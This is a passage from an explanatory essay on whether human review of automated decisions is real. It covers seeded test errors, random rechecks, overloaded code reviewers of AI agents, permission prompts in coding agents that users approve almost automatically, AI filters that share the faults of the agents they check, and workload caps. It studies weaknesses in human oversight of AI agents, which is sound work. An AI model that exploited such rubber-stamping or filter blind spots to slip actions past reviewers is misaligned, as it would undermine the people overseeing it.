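A record of which documents the reviewer opened is more useful than total review time. Of the 50 errors in Pell's claims, 15 were misread dates and 25 were visible only in an attachment. Suppose he makes no phone calls and the log shows that he opened the attachments in a random tenth of cases. He would then catch at most 17.5 errors on average, or 35%. The log can't show whether he read what he opened, so his detection rate may be much lower.

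### Appeals, and the cases nobody appeals

Suppose an insurer has the appeal and reversal rates alleged in the Lokken lawsuit, so that 100,000 refusals lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Even if the insurer decided every appeal correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all 99,800 refusals that nobody appealed were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

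More appeals would help only if the people who appeal resembled those who don't. Money, time and a helpful doctor probably affect who appeals, as well as the strength of the case. Appeals also tend to reveal only errors that hurt the claimant, because people who receive a benefit by mistake rarely complain. Unemployed people in Poland had no procedure for appealing against their profiles, so a reversal rate there would have been meaningless.

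The insurer can learn far more from a modest random sample. If it carefully rechecks 400 of the 99,800 refusals that nobody appealed and finds 40 wrong, the error rate among all unappealed refusals is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 13%. That narrows the range from nearly 100 percentage points to about six, and including the 180 reversals hardly changes the estimate.

Rechecking with more programs would be cheaper but risky, because they may make the same mistakes. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had eight configurations of GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics. All eight gave the same answer for about three-quarters of the questions, but 191 of those shared answers, about a fifth, differed from the human coders' label. The coders may have made some mistakes too, but unanimity didn't prove that an answer was correct. Unrelated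 programs might share fewer errors than these eight configurations, which all used the same underlying model.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

When errors are rare, random rechecks turn up too few to measure a reviewer's detection rate. If 1% of outputs are wrong, an agency has to recheck about 5,000 to find 50 errors. It can instead plant 50 outputs it knows to be wrong, called seeded errors, and count how many the reviewer catches. The technical fault in Allegheny County's scoring tool created a similar test by accident.

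The number of seeded errors needed depends on the question. The table assumes that a reviewer catches 70% of them.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40–89% |
| 50 | 35 | 56–81% |
| 400 | 280 | 65–74% |

Ten test claims are too few to compare two decent reviewers, but they can identify a rubber stamp. A reviewer with a true detection rate of 70% would catch two or fewer in only about one of every 600 sets of ten. If a reviewer misses 30 out of 30, we can be fairly confident that his detection rate is below 10%. Pell reviews 250 claims a day, so if one claim in a hundred is a test, he reviews 50 test claims in four working weeks.

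The seeded errors have to resemble real ones. If Pell checks only dates and the agency plants only misread dates, he could score 100% while catching 30% of real errors. The agency could avoid this by planting each kind of error as often as it really occurs and reporting the results for each kind separately. It could base the tests on past mistakes, but it knows only the mistakes somebody found, so the tests would omit any kind that everyone overlooks. The agency could also test reviewers on cases with known outcomes. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) asked people to predict whether released prisoners would reoffend, with help from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi.

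Reviewers may also learn to recognize the tests. An invented claimant might have no earlier correspondence, or the same closure notice might turn up three times in a month. Pell could then pass the tests by being careful only with files that looked odd. The agency can check for this by comparing his results on seeded errors with his results on real errors found through random rechecks. If he catches 90% of the seeded errors and 30% of the real ones, he has probably learned to spot the tests, or the tests are too easy. His detection rate may also fall when the tests stop even if he never recognized them, because frequent tests make errors less rare, which can itself make people more watchful.

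A reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error, so the agency also has to look at his overrides of correct outputs, or it will reward him for refusing to approve anything. It must also stop any seeded errors he approves from affecting a real person.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

Few institutions have published error rates for decisions made with and without human involvement. One exception is the audit of Michigan's MiDAS system, which reported error rates of 93% for fully automated fraud accusations and 44% for those involving a person.

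These are error rates among the accusations that the agency made. They leave out the accusations that staff stopped, so we can't calculate a detection rate from them or tell whether human review explains the difference.

Suppose staff received the same mix of cases as the machine. Of 1,000 people it suspected, 930 would be innocent and 70 guilty. If staff accused all 70 guilty people, they must also have accused about 55 innocent ones for 44% of their accusations to be wrong. They would have cleared the other 875, catching 94% of the machine's errors. Alternatively, suppose only 44% of the suspicions that reached staff were wrong. Staff could then have approved every one unread and still had 44% of their accusations turn out wrong.

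The two groups of cases may well have differed, since those that reached staff may have included more in which the person had answered the questionnaires or an employer had supplied evidence. "Human involvement" may also have meant anything from a full investigation to a few clicks. Michigan could have separated the effect of review from that of differences between the cases by sending a random half of the suspected frauds to staff, or at least by recording how many suspicions staff dropped.

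### The records an outsider needs

An outsider who wants to judge a review process could manage with three records:

- a log of every output, including those that no person saw, with the reviewer's action and any change to the inputs
- a recheck of the overrides
- a recheck of a random sample of the approvals

The people rechecking decisions shouldn't know what the program or the reviewer decided, because they may defer to either one. They also need access to whatever would reveal an error, even if that means phoning the employer.

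Suppose Pell has handled 10,000 claims at his usual rates and overridden 200 of them. According to the rechecks, 150 of those overrides corrected an error and 50 created one. Of 400 approvals chosen at random, 14 are wrong, which implies about 343 errors among all 9,800 approvals. Pell has therefore caught about 150 of 493 errors, or 30%. Because the sample is small, his true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 42%, but the estimate is precise enough to distinguish him from a reviewer who catches 90%.

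At Office A, where only 10 of 9,900 approvals are wrong, a sample of 400 would probably contain no errors. The outsider would then know that few errors were getting through, but not whether this was because of the reviewer or the program. The outsider would need seeded errors as a fourth record only to answer that question.

The log has to include outputs that nobody reviewed, because an agency can change its override rate by changing which cases it sends to people. When Yorke applied one confidence threshold to all eight configurations of GPT-4o, the share of outputs flagged for human review ranged from 0.9% to 41%. She also examined 37 British and EU policy documents on AI in public services. The documents call for testing and human oversight, but they don't consistently call for organizations to report how outputs reach a reviewer.

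## Approving the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out many steps toward a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The program at Rita Dunne's agency only reads a file and recommends a decision. An agent could write to her employer, read the reply, draft the letter and update her payment record. Tom Pell might have to approve each of those steps, or he might see only the finished decision.

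Most of the evidence on approving agents' work comes from software development. Software development accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through the AI company Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Programmers approve single steps when an agent asks permission to run a command, and finished work when they review a colleague's code. Code is relatively easy to check, because programs can test it automatically and errors surface quickly. Reid and colleagues point out that in law, a qualified person has to assess the result.

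### Cheap proposals and repeated faults

When people had to write every proposal, the effort limited how many reached a reviewer. Agents remove most of that limit. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) quotes Harjot Gill, who runs the code review company CodeRabbit, as saying that managers used to ration engineers' time before anyone wrote code, whereas now "review is the only gate left". Gill has a commercial interest in this view because his company sells review tools.

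Agents can also repeat one fault thousands of times. If a clerk misunderstands the rule on late claims, the mistake affects only that clerk's files, but agents that run the same model with the same instructions may all make the same mistake. This could make the fault easier to discover. Suppose it spoils 100 decisions a day and a reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing it in any one of them. He will let about 95 through, though he has a better than 99% chance of noticing at least one, and he can then look for the others. But if the relevant document never appears on his screen, he will miss the fault all 100 times.

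The agent often also writes the summary that the reviewer reads. If an agent misread Dunne's closure notice, its summary would probably repeat the mistake, and Pell would find that the summary and the decision agreed. Summaries can also be too long. The software engineer Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, complains that agents' descriptions of code changes are complete but so long that it takes a lot of time to understand what a change is about.

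### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of reviewers under this kind of load. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

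The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. By then, about 90% carried the company's label for AI-written changes, and the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61. Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues can't say exactly how much of the increase it caused. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output 1.46-fold. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

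The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and they approved the rest of the changes they reviewed without comment.

The table below applies these percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 changes. The results are rough because the percentages are rounded and may not all cover the same months.

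| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

So people commented on more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Some silent approvals probably came from careful reviewers who found nothing wrong. But if the extra changes were as likely to have problems as the earlier ones, and reviewers checked them as carefully, comments should have increased too. Perhaps the AI tools had already found the problems. I expect limited attention is at least part of the explanation, but the records aren't enough to tell.

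Reviewers don't seem to have approved AI-written changes more easily than others. He et al. compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. After the mandate, AI-written changes were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. This pattern fits reviewer overload better than automation bias.

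Careful review also stayed slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that drew a human comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept pace by sending a smaller share of changes through careful review.

Open-source projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people caused it. Among contributors who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. But their rate was already about 50% in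 early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can't fully explain why it is low.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Without AI, the pattern is reversed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) adds that people often steer the agent instead of independently checking its code. But it also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code, so those who do review it may work harder.

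### Did the missing reviews do any harm?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. One explanation is that the lost human review had little effect, or that AI reviewers replaced it adequately.

A check on follow-up work supports this. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they were more active in general, not especially in fixing bugs.

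However, a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and undoes the change instead of patching it. Bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new. Their follow-up check would miss a repair made by another developer or more than two weeks later. The share of AI-written changes rose fastest after November 2025, so much of that code was less than six months old when the study ended, and a security hole can go unnoticed for longer than that.

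Small increases in harm would also be hard to see. Human review coverage fell by 21 percentage points. Suppose that one in every 100 of the changes that no longer got human review contained a serious fault that a reviewer would have caught. Even if developers later reverted all of those changes, the revert rate would rise by only 0.21 percentage points, which is 21 serious faults a month for a team making 10,000 changes a month.

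The flat rates are therefore good evidence against the idea that quality suddenly collapsed, which is all He and colleagues claim, but weak evidence that losing review did no harm. They also don't measure what people used to learn about the code by reviewing it. The company was an unusually favourable setting, with many new repositories and no limits on spending for AI tools, so other companies may fare worse.

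### How people answer permission prompts

Coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are probably harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users approve them unread. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Some of these users may just want something different, but users evidently give plans more thought than single commands.

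Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they weren't working on their own projects. They may have cared less about damage than a programmer would, or grown bored sooner. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, the result measures detection directly, unlike the approval rate.

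Users often approve agents' actions without proper review, partly because the prompts give them too little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

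Users also approve fewer steps individually as they gain experience. The Decoder describes an Anthropic study from early 2026 in which new users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. The agent then continues unless the user objects, so these users no longer sign off on its work.

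*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, and not because they trust it more. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read them carefully. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the program not to ask again about commands.

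### Three people and 2,000 rulings a day

Agents could also make decisions about people's rights or money. The following example is invented. No study of a body that uses agents this way seems to exist, so the example's conclusions are inferred from arithmetic and from other kinds of review.

Suppose an online marketplace sets up a board to settle disputes between buyers and sellers. AI agents collect the evidence and write 2,000 rulings a day, and a ruling takes effect only when one of the board's three human members ratifies it. If each member works eight hours without a break, they can spend an average of 43 seconds on each ruling. If a proper review takes six minutes, the board needs 200 hours of review a day, or 25 people. If every ruling needs three reviewers, each member has only 14 seconds per ruling, and six-minute reviews would require 75 people.

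In 43 seconds, a member could read about 170 words, which might cover the agent's summary but not the messages and photographs behind it. The member could catch a ruling that contradicted itself, but would be rubber-stamping any ruling whose error showed only in the evidence. The software company could leave some changes unreviewed when its reviewers fell behind, but every ruling by the board needs a signature, so members who fall behind can catch up only by spending less time on each one.

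The members would have formal authority over every ruling, but whoever chose the agents' model and wrote their instructions would have real authority over most rulings.

### Letting AI reviewers filter the load

The marketplace could have a second AI system check all 2,000 rulings and refer only the doubtful ones to the members. If it referred 200, the members would have just over seven minutes for each.

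Suppose 100 of the day's rulings are wrong, and members catch 15% of the errors they see when they have 43 seconds and 70% when they have seven minutes.

| Arrangement | Wrong rulings that reach members | Wrong rulings they catch | Wrong rulings that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members review everything | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| The filter refers 80% of errors | 80 | 56 | 44 |
| The filter shares the agents' main fault and refers 10% of errors | 10 | 7 | 93 |

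A good filter roughly halves the number of wrong rulings without extra staff. It would also raise the share of wrong rulings in the members' queue from 5% to 40%, and people find common errors more easily than rare ones.

Anthropic's experiment shows that an automated check can do far better than hurried people, at least when the danger is obvious. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. But Anthropic doesn't say how often the check would block harmless commands. It is also much harder to decide which party to a dispute is telling the truth than to recognize a destructive command.

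The situation in the bottom row of the table is a real danger if the filter resembles the agents it checks. Kerner reports that in a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. An agent may catch its own slips on a second reading, but if it misunderstood the rule the first time, it may well misunderstand it again.

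Even with a good filter, the members decide only the 200 rulings they see. Signing the other 1,800 in a batch would be rubber-stamping, so it would be more honest to record them as automated decisions. The members could still have the power to review any ruling, change which rulings the filter refers to them and stop the agents. Those powers matter, but when the filter passes a wrong ruling, they help the buyer only if she complains or a member happens to review it.

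Whoever sets the filter controls how much the members see. If the members fall behind, the marketplace can set the filter to refer 100 rulings instead of 200, and the queue will look healthy again. He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and track the code that people no longer examine. The board's members would need to make that decision themselves. Otherwise, the marketplace could reduce their authority even though they would still sign off on the rulings they received.

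Bakker would place responsibility earlier, with the developer who submits a change. The developer should understand its effects and risks and use agents to look for bugs before asking colleagues to review it. Someone who submits two or three changes a day can do this, but nobody at the disputes board has followed a ruling from the start. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. A filter can free up time for this, but the reviewer has to examine those actions much more closely than the testers examined their prompts.

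## Ways to keep review real, and what each costs

Reviewers may approve wrong outputs because they lack time, are used to seeing correct outputs, tend to defer to the machine, or benefit from not looking. A remedy for one cause can leave the others untouched. Workload caps address only the lack of time, but they have an unusually long record because American laboratories have worked under one since the early 1990s.

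### A hundred slides a day

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a slide of cells that a technician searches under a microscope for signs of cancer or changes that could lead to it. Most slides are normal. If the technician misses an abnormality, the patient gets a reassuring letter and has no reason to complain.

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal exposed "Pap mills", laboratories that gave their screeners an incentive to rush. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, reports that some laboratories had paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress passed a law on laboratory standards the next year, and the federal rules that followed limit each person to 100 slides in 24 hours across all laboratories. Screeners must take at least eight hours to examine 100 slides, an average of 4.8 minutes each, so someone who screens for four hours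 may examine only 50. Laboratories must also set a personal limit for each screener, reassess it every six months and re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners call negative.

The limit of 100 had no scientific basis, according to Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed. PathologyOutlines lists lower daily limits in other countries, with 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia and 32 in the UK. California also sets its limit at 80 a day, and Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026) would set the same limit for gynecological slides in New York.

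Moriarty credits the cap with much of the improvement in smear screening since 1988, but laboratories changed several other things at the same time. Two experiments in which screeners sped up provide better evidence. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) studied three screeners who used an imaging system that picks out 22 spots on each slide. If any spot looks abnormal, the screener examines the whole slide. The three worked at their usual speed, then as fast as they thought safe, and then about 15% faster again. Levi and colleagues repeated the experiment elsewhere with a different system, and Elsheikh (2012) reports their results in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*.

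| | Elsheikh and colleagues: usual speed → fastest | Levi and colleagues: usual speed → fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Slides a day | 88 → 119 | 77 → 114 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 → 3.7 | 5.5 → 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25% → 20% | 38% → 19% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% → 8.3% | 15.5% → 10.5% |

In the first study, the three screeners' individual counts give 8.6% abnormal in the last phase, not the 8.3% in the totals, but that is still a clear fall. The studies covered only six screeners over a couple of months, and the screeners might have adapted with more time. Still, both groups found fewer abnormalities at about 115 slides a day than at about 80, which suggests that a cap somewhere in that range protects patients.

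### How laboratories got round the cap

Imaging systems weakened the cap by changing what counted as a slide. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first of them with a limit of 200 slides a day. That limit was based partly on a trial in which one screener averaged only 4.2 hours a day at the microscope. The manufacturer scaled that screener's result up to 230 slides in eight hours. Elsheikh calculates that a screener who reviewed 200 slides in eight hours would have 144 seconds for each. Handling the slide and using the computer would take 91 seconds, leaving 2.4 seconds for each of the 22 spots.

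The agency clarified the count in 2010. A slide counts as half if the screener checks only the selected spots, and as one and a half if it also needs a full examination. A professional task force then recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day by this count, which permits 100 actual slides if 20 need a full examination. Any institution with a cap could face the same problem. If Tom Pell's agency limited him to 100 decisions a day, his manager could count a batch of 40 refusals as one decision.

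A maximum can also become the norm. The rules forbid laboratories to use the cap as a performance target, but one inspector told Paxton that 95 to 99% of screeners had a personal limit of exactly 100 slides. He had also never seen a laboratory discover on its own that a screener had exceeded the limit. But most laboratories may not have needed the cap. A professional body, ASCP (2012), cites a survey in which 59 of 67 New York laboratories reported rates no higher than 50 to 69 slides a day. A cap can be worthwhile even if it restrains only the few laboratories that would otherwise go much faster.

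The required re-examination of negatives has worked less well. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, most American laboratories report catching well over 95% of abnormal slides, while the figure in large blinded studies is around 80%. The gap arises because the second look finds only about 30% of the misses if the mildest abnormalities are included, and none of the more serious ones. Suppose 100 slides in 1,000 are abnormal and a screener catches 80. Even if the laboratory re-examined every negative, it would find only 6 of the 20 misses and conclude that the screener had caught 80 out of 86, or 93%.

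Laboratories in Canada and Britain instead have another person look at the slides before the regular screener does, then measure how many of the abnormal slides found by that person the screener also catches. In effect, those slides are seeded errors made from real cases. The American experience is also a warning to any agency that audits its approvals, because an auditor who checks no more thoroughly than Pell did will mostly confirm his mistakes.

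Caps on reviewers' workloads cost money. *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992) describes opponents' argument that stricter rules would raise the price of smear tests and so keep vulnerable women from having them. At Pell's agency, a cap that left five minutes for each of 500 claims would require six reviewers instead of two. The cap also wouldn't ensure that reviewers used the full five minutes.

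### Limits on what enters the queue

When each reviewer's caseload is capped, the institution still has to decide what to do with the excess cases. If it can't hire enough reviewers, it has to send fewer decisions to review. Otherwise, according to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), approval becomes only a formal requirement.

Naito proposes doing this without judging what a submission says. A patent office, for example, would score each application by counting its claims, pages and references, and would fix the hours its examiners spend on review at, say, 100 a week. Short applications from people within their allowance would join the queue directly. Anyone who wanted to submit more would have to give up time for each extra application, perhaps by waiting two hours or longer at an office that checks identity. Naito describes this wait only to show that such a scheme is possible and doesn't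 recommend it, partly because it would be hard on disabled applicants and those who live far away.

The fixed hours protect the examiners' time, but applicants may wait longer because the backlog can still grow. In Naito's simulation, the load exceeds capacity a median of three years later under the scheme than with hiring and training alone. Most of the simulated cases show no gain if applicants learn to beat the score within about six years. The inputs are assumptions, so the simulation is mainly useful for showing which assumptions affect the result.

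Applicants learn to adapt to the rules. After the European Patent Office began charging for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims while keeping the same breadth of protection. A limit on the number of submissions similarly encourages people to make each one longer. Rich applicants could also hire people to wait for them. In one of Naito's examples, where an application is worth $10,000 to its owner, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours before hiring someone at $30 an hour stopped being worthwhile.

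This remedy suits patents better than unemployment benefit. Rita Dunne files one claim because she lost her job, and making her wait in an office would punish her for the agency's lack of staff. But the agency could limit its own program, for instance by capping each day's proposed refusals at the number its reviewers can read.

Reid and colleagues recommend something similar for AI agents. The organization sets a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and risk level, and tracks the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Overload then causes delays instead of leaving reviewers less time for each case.

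The effect of a delay on claimants depends on whether they are paid while they wait. If Dunne gets nothing until Pell reaches her file, she may be unable to pay her rent, while the backlog costs the agency little. If the agency must start paying after ten days unless someone has reviewed the refusal, a backlog costs it money and gives it a reason to hire. It would also pay some people who turn out not to qualify, and might not get the money back. The obvious way to get around either rule is to raise the threshold whenever the queue grows, so the manager who has to clear the queue shouldn't set the threshold.

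### Reading fewer cases, but reading them

Institutions can also keep the volume and review only some of the decisions. Suppose 120 of the 500 recommendations at Pell's agency are refusals. At five minutes each, he and his colleague could read all of them in ten hours. In the remaining four hours, they could read 48 of the 380 proposed payments, chosen at random. The agency would properly review the decisions most likely to hurt someone and, after a month, have a fair estimate of how often the payments are wrong.

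The drawback is that nobody checks 332 payments a day. A claimant who is wrongly paid too little may be as badly off as Dunne, so the sorting has to depend on the harm an error would do, not just on whether the program's result is "refuse". A manager could also shrink the high-risk group to fit the staff available, as at the imaginary disputes board. Reid and colleagues would leave irreversible, novel and low-confidence actions to people however heavy the workload. They also advise reserving some decisions for people to make from scratch, so that reviewers keep the skills they need.

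The Swedish MASAI trial provides the best evidence that review can improve when humans do less of it. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. Between 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this procedure or one where a program first scored the images from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read images scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk images, marks on suspicious areas.

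The trial's final results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026. They added figures on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one due. The figures on workload and detection had appeared the year before.

| | With the program | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
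| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. The drop in interval cancers could be chance, but the trial was designed to test whether the new procedure was meaningfully worse, and it wasn't. Some of the 76 may have been slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the woman, a known problem with any more sensitive screening, but the lower number of interval cancers is some reassurance that finding the rest was useful.

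MASAI doesn't support removing people altogether, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting the images from that of marking them. The radiologists were mostly experienced, and the trial used one program in one country. Perhaps the most important difference from a benefits agency is that a missed cancer is usually discovered within a few years, so the researchers could count the errors that both procedures let through. If Dunne doesn't appeal, her agency will find its error only by looking for it.

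### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Even with more time and fewer cases, a reviewer can still defer to the program's recommendation. One way to reduce this deference is to hide the recommendation until he has recorded his own decision. Pell would open Dunne's file, choose "pay" or "refuse", and only then see the program's recommendation. If the two matched, the decision would go out; otherwise, he would look again or pass the claim to a colleague.

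Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with other ways of making people think before accepting advice. About 200 participants chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in a meal with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They relied less on its wrong advice under these designs than when it only showed its recommendation and an explanation. But they liked the most effective designs least, so an employer that chose its software by staff satisfaction might well reject them.

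In a less encouraging study of 19 veterinary radiologists, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer can make people defend it, so the method makes reviewers more independent without necessarily making them more accurate. It will do the most good where the reviewer has information the program lacks, as the Allegheny call workers did.

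The extra step didn't lengthen the radiologists' work, but they were reading every image anyway. Someone who has been approving summaries in ten seconds would have to read the file to decide first, and the agency would lose most of the time the program saved. It could limit this loss by hiding the recommendation in only a random tenth of claims. Pell wouldn't be more careful with the rest, but the agency would learn how often he reaches the program's conclusion on his own.

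Reviewers who must answer before seeing the program's recommendation can enter anything and then switch to the program's answer. A log of first and final answers would expose someone who always switches. Reviewers can also infer the recommendation from which cases they receive. Cigna's medical directors received PxDx claims only when the codes didn't match, so hiding the word "deny" from them would have changed nothing. Hiding the recommendation from Pell would work only if the queue contained both proposed payments and proposed refusals.

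### Planted errors as routine

Airports have used seeded errors for decades to keep screeners alert and to measure their detection rate. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software displays a message identifying the item as a test. The screener therefore learns of a miss immediately, and threats seem less rare, as they did in the experiment by Becker and colleagues.

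For Pell's agency, one test per hundred claims would take about 1% of the reviewers' time, plus the work of writing convincing test files and replacing them often. Reid and colleagues suggest also using real past cases, which experts first decide with ample time and reviewers then decide under their normal load. The gap between the two results shows how much the load worsens review, though only for the kinds of error that the experts can find.

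Reviewers may get better at the test without getting better at the job. Moriarty complained to Paxton that the proficiency tests required of American smear screeners use unusually clear slides, so that everyone agrees on the answer, and that in her view people have mainly improved at taking the test. Airports have a related problem, because the projected images test only the reading of X-rays. In 2015, news reports of a leaked government test said that undercover investigators had got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Some had carried the items on their bodies, which the projected images don't train screeners to search. The following year, the US Government Accountability Office found that the airport security agency's records of its image tests were incomplete, so the agency couldn't have made full use of them.

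### Pay and ratings that don't depend on volume

If reviewers gain nothing by checking carefully, testing them with seeded errors will help only when the results affect them. Paying by the case discourages careful review, since every minute spent on one case delays payment for the next. An employer can instead pay a salary and rate reviewers on the seeded errors they catch and on rechecks of their decisions.

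Removing the bonus may not be enough. Elsheikh and colleagues told their screeners that the faster pace was an expectation and not a quota, but the screeners set themselves one anyway, and two used timers. They stopped discussing hard slides with colleagues because it took too long, and they later said they had thought less about patients and felt guilty. So an employer that wants careful review may have to stop publishing individual speeds, or at least stop giving them to the reviewers' managers in monthly reports like Cigna's.

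American benefits regulations bar employers' health plans from basing the pay or promotion of people who decide claims on how likely they are to support a refusal. A scorecard that counts cases cleared doesn't obviously break this rule, even when nearly every case is a refusal. A broader rule against rating reviewers by volume would close that gap, though managers could still praise the fastest people informally.

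The drawback is lower output. Elsheikh's screeners got through about a quarter fewer slides a day at their usual pace than at their fastest. Some reviewers on a salary would also do very little, so an employer needs to keep some minimum, ideally one low enough that a careful reviewer never has to think about it.

### Laws that require a doctor to refuse

Several American states have tried to fix automated insurance refusals by specifying who may refuse care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review care. Under the law, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide that care isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The software must also use information about the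 patient, not only data about groups.

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

Both laws require more than a signature. A doctor who refuses fifty claims in ten seconds without seeing a record can't have considered each patient's clinical history or exercised independent judgment on each claim. California's law is clearer because it lists what the doctor must consider, whereas an Arizona insurer could argue about how much reading independent judgment requires.

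Neither law sets a minimum review time or requires a log of the records the doctor opened. Leaving out a minimum time is defensible, because some refusals are simple and a doctor can wait out the minimum without reading anything. The missing log matters more, because without it a regulator has to investigate an insurer to find out whether its doctors read the records, and a patient with a signed letter cannot find out.

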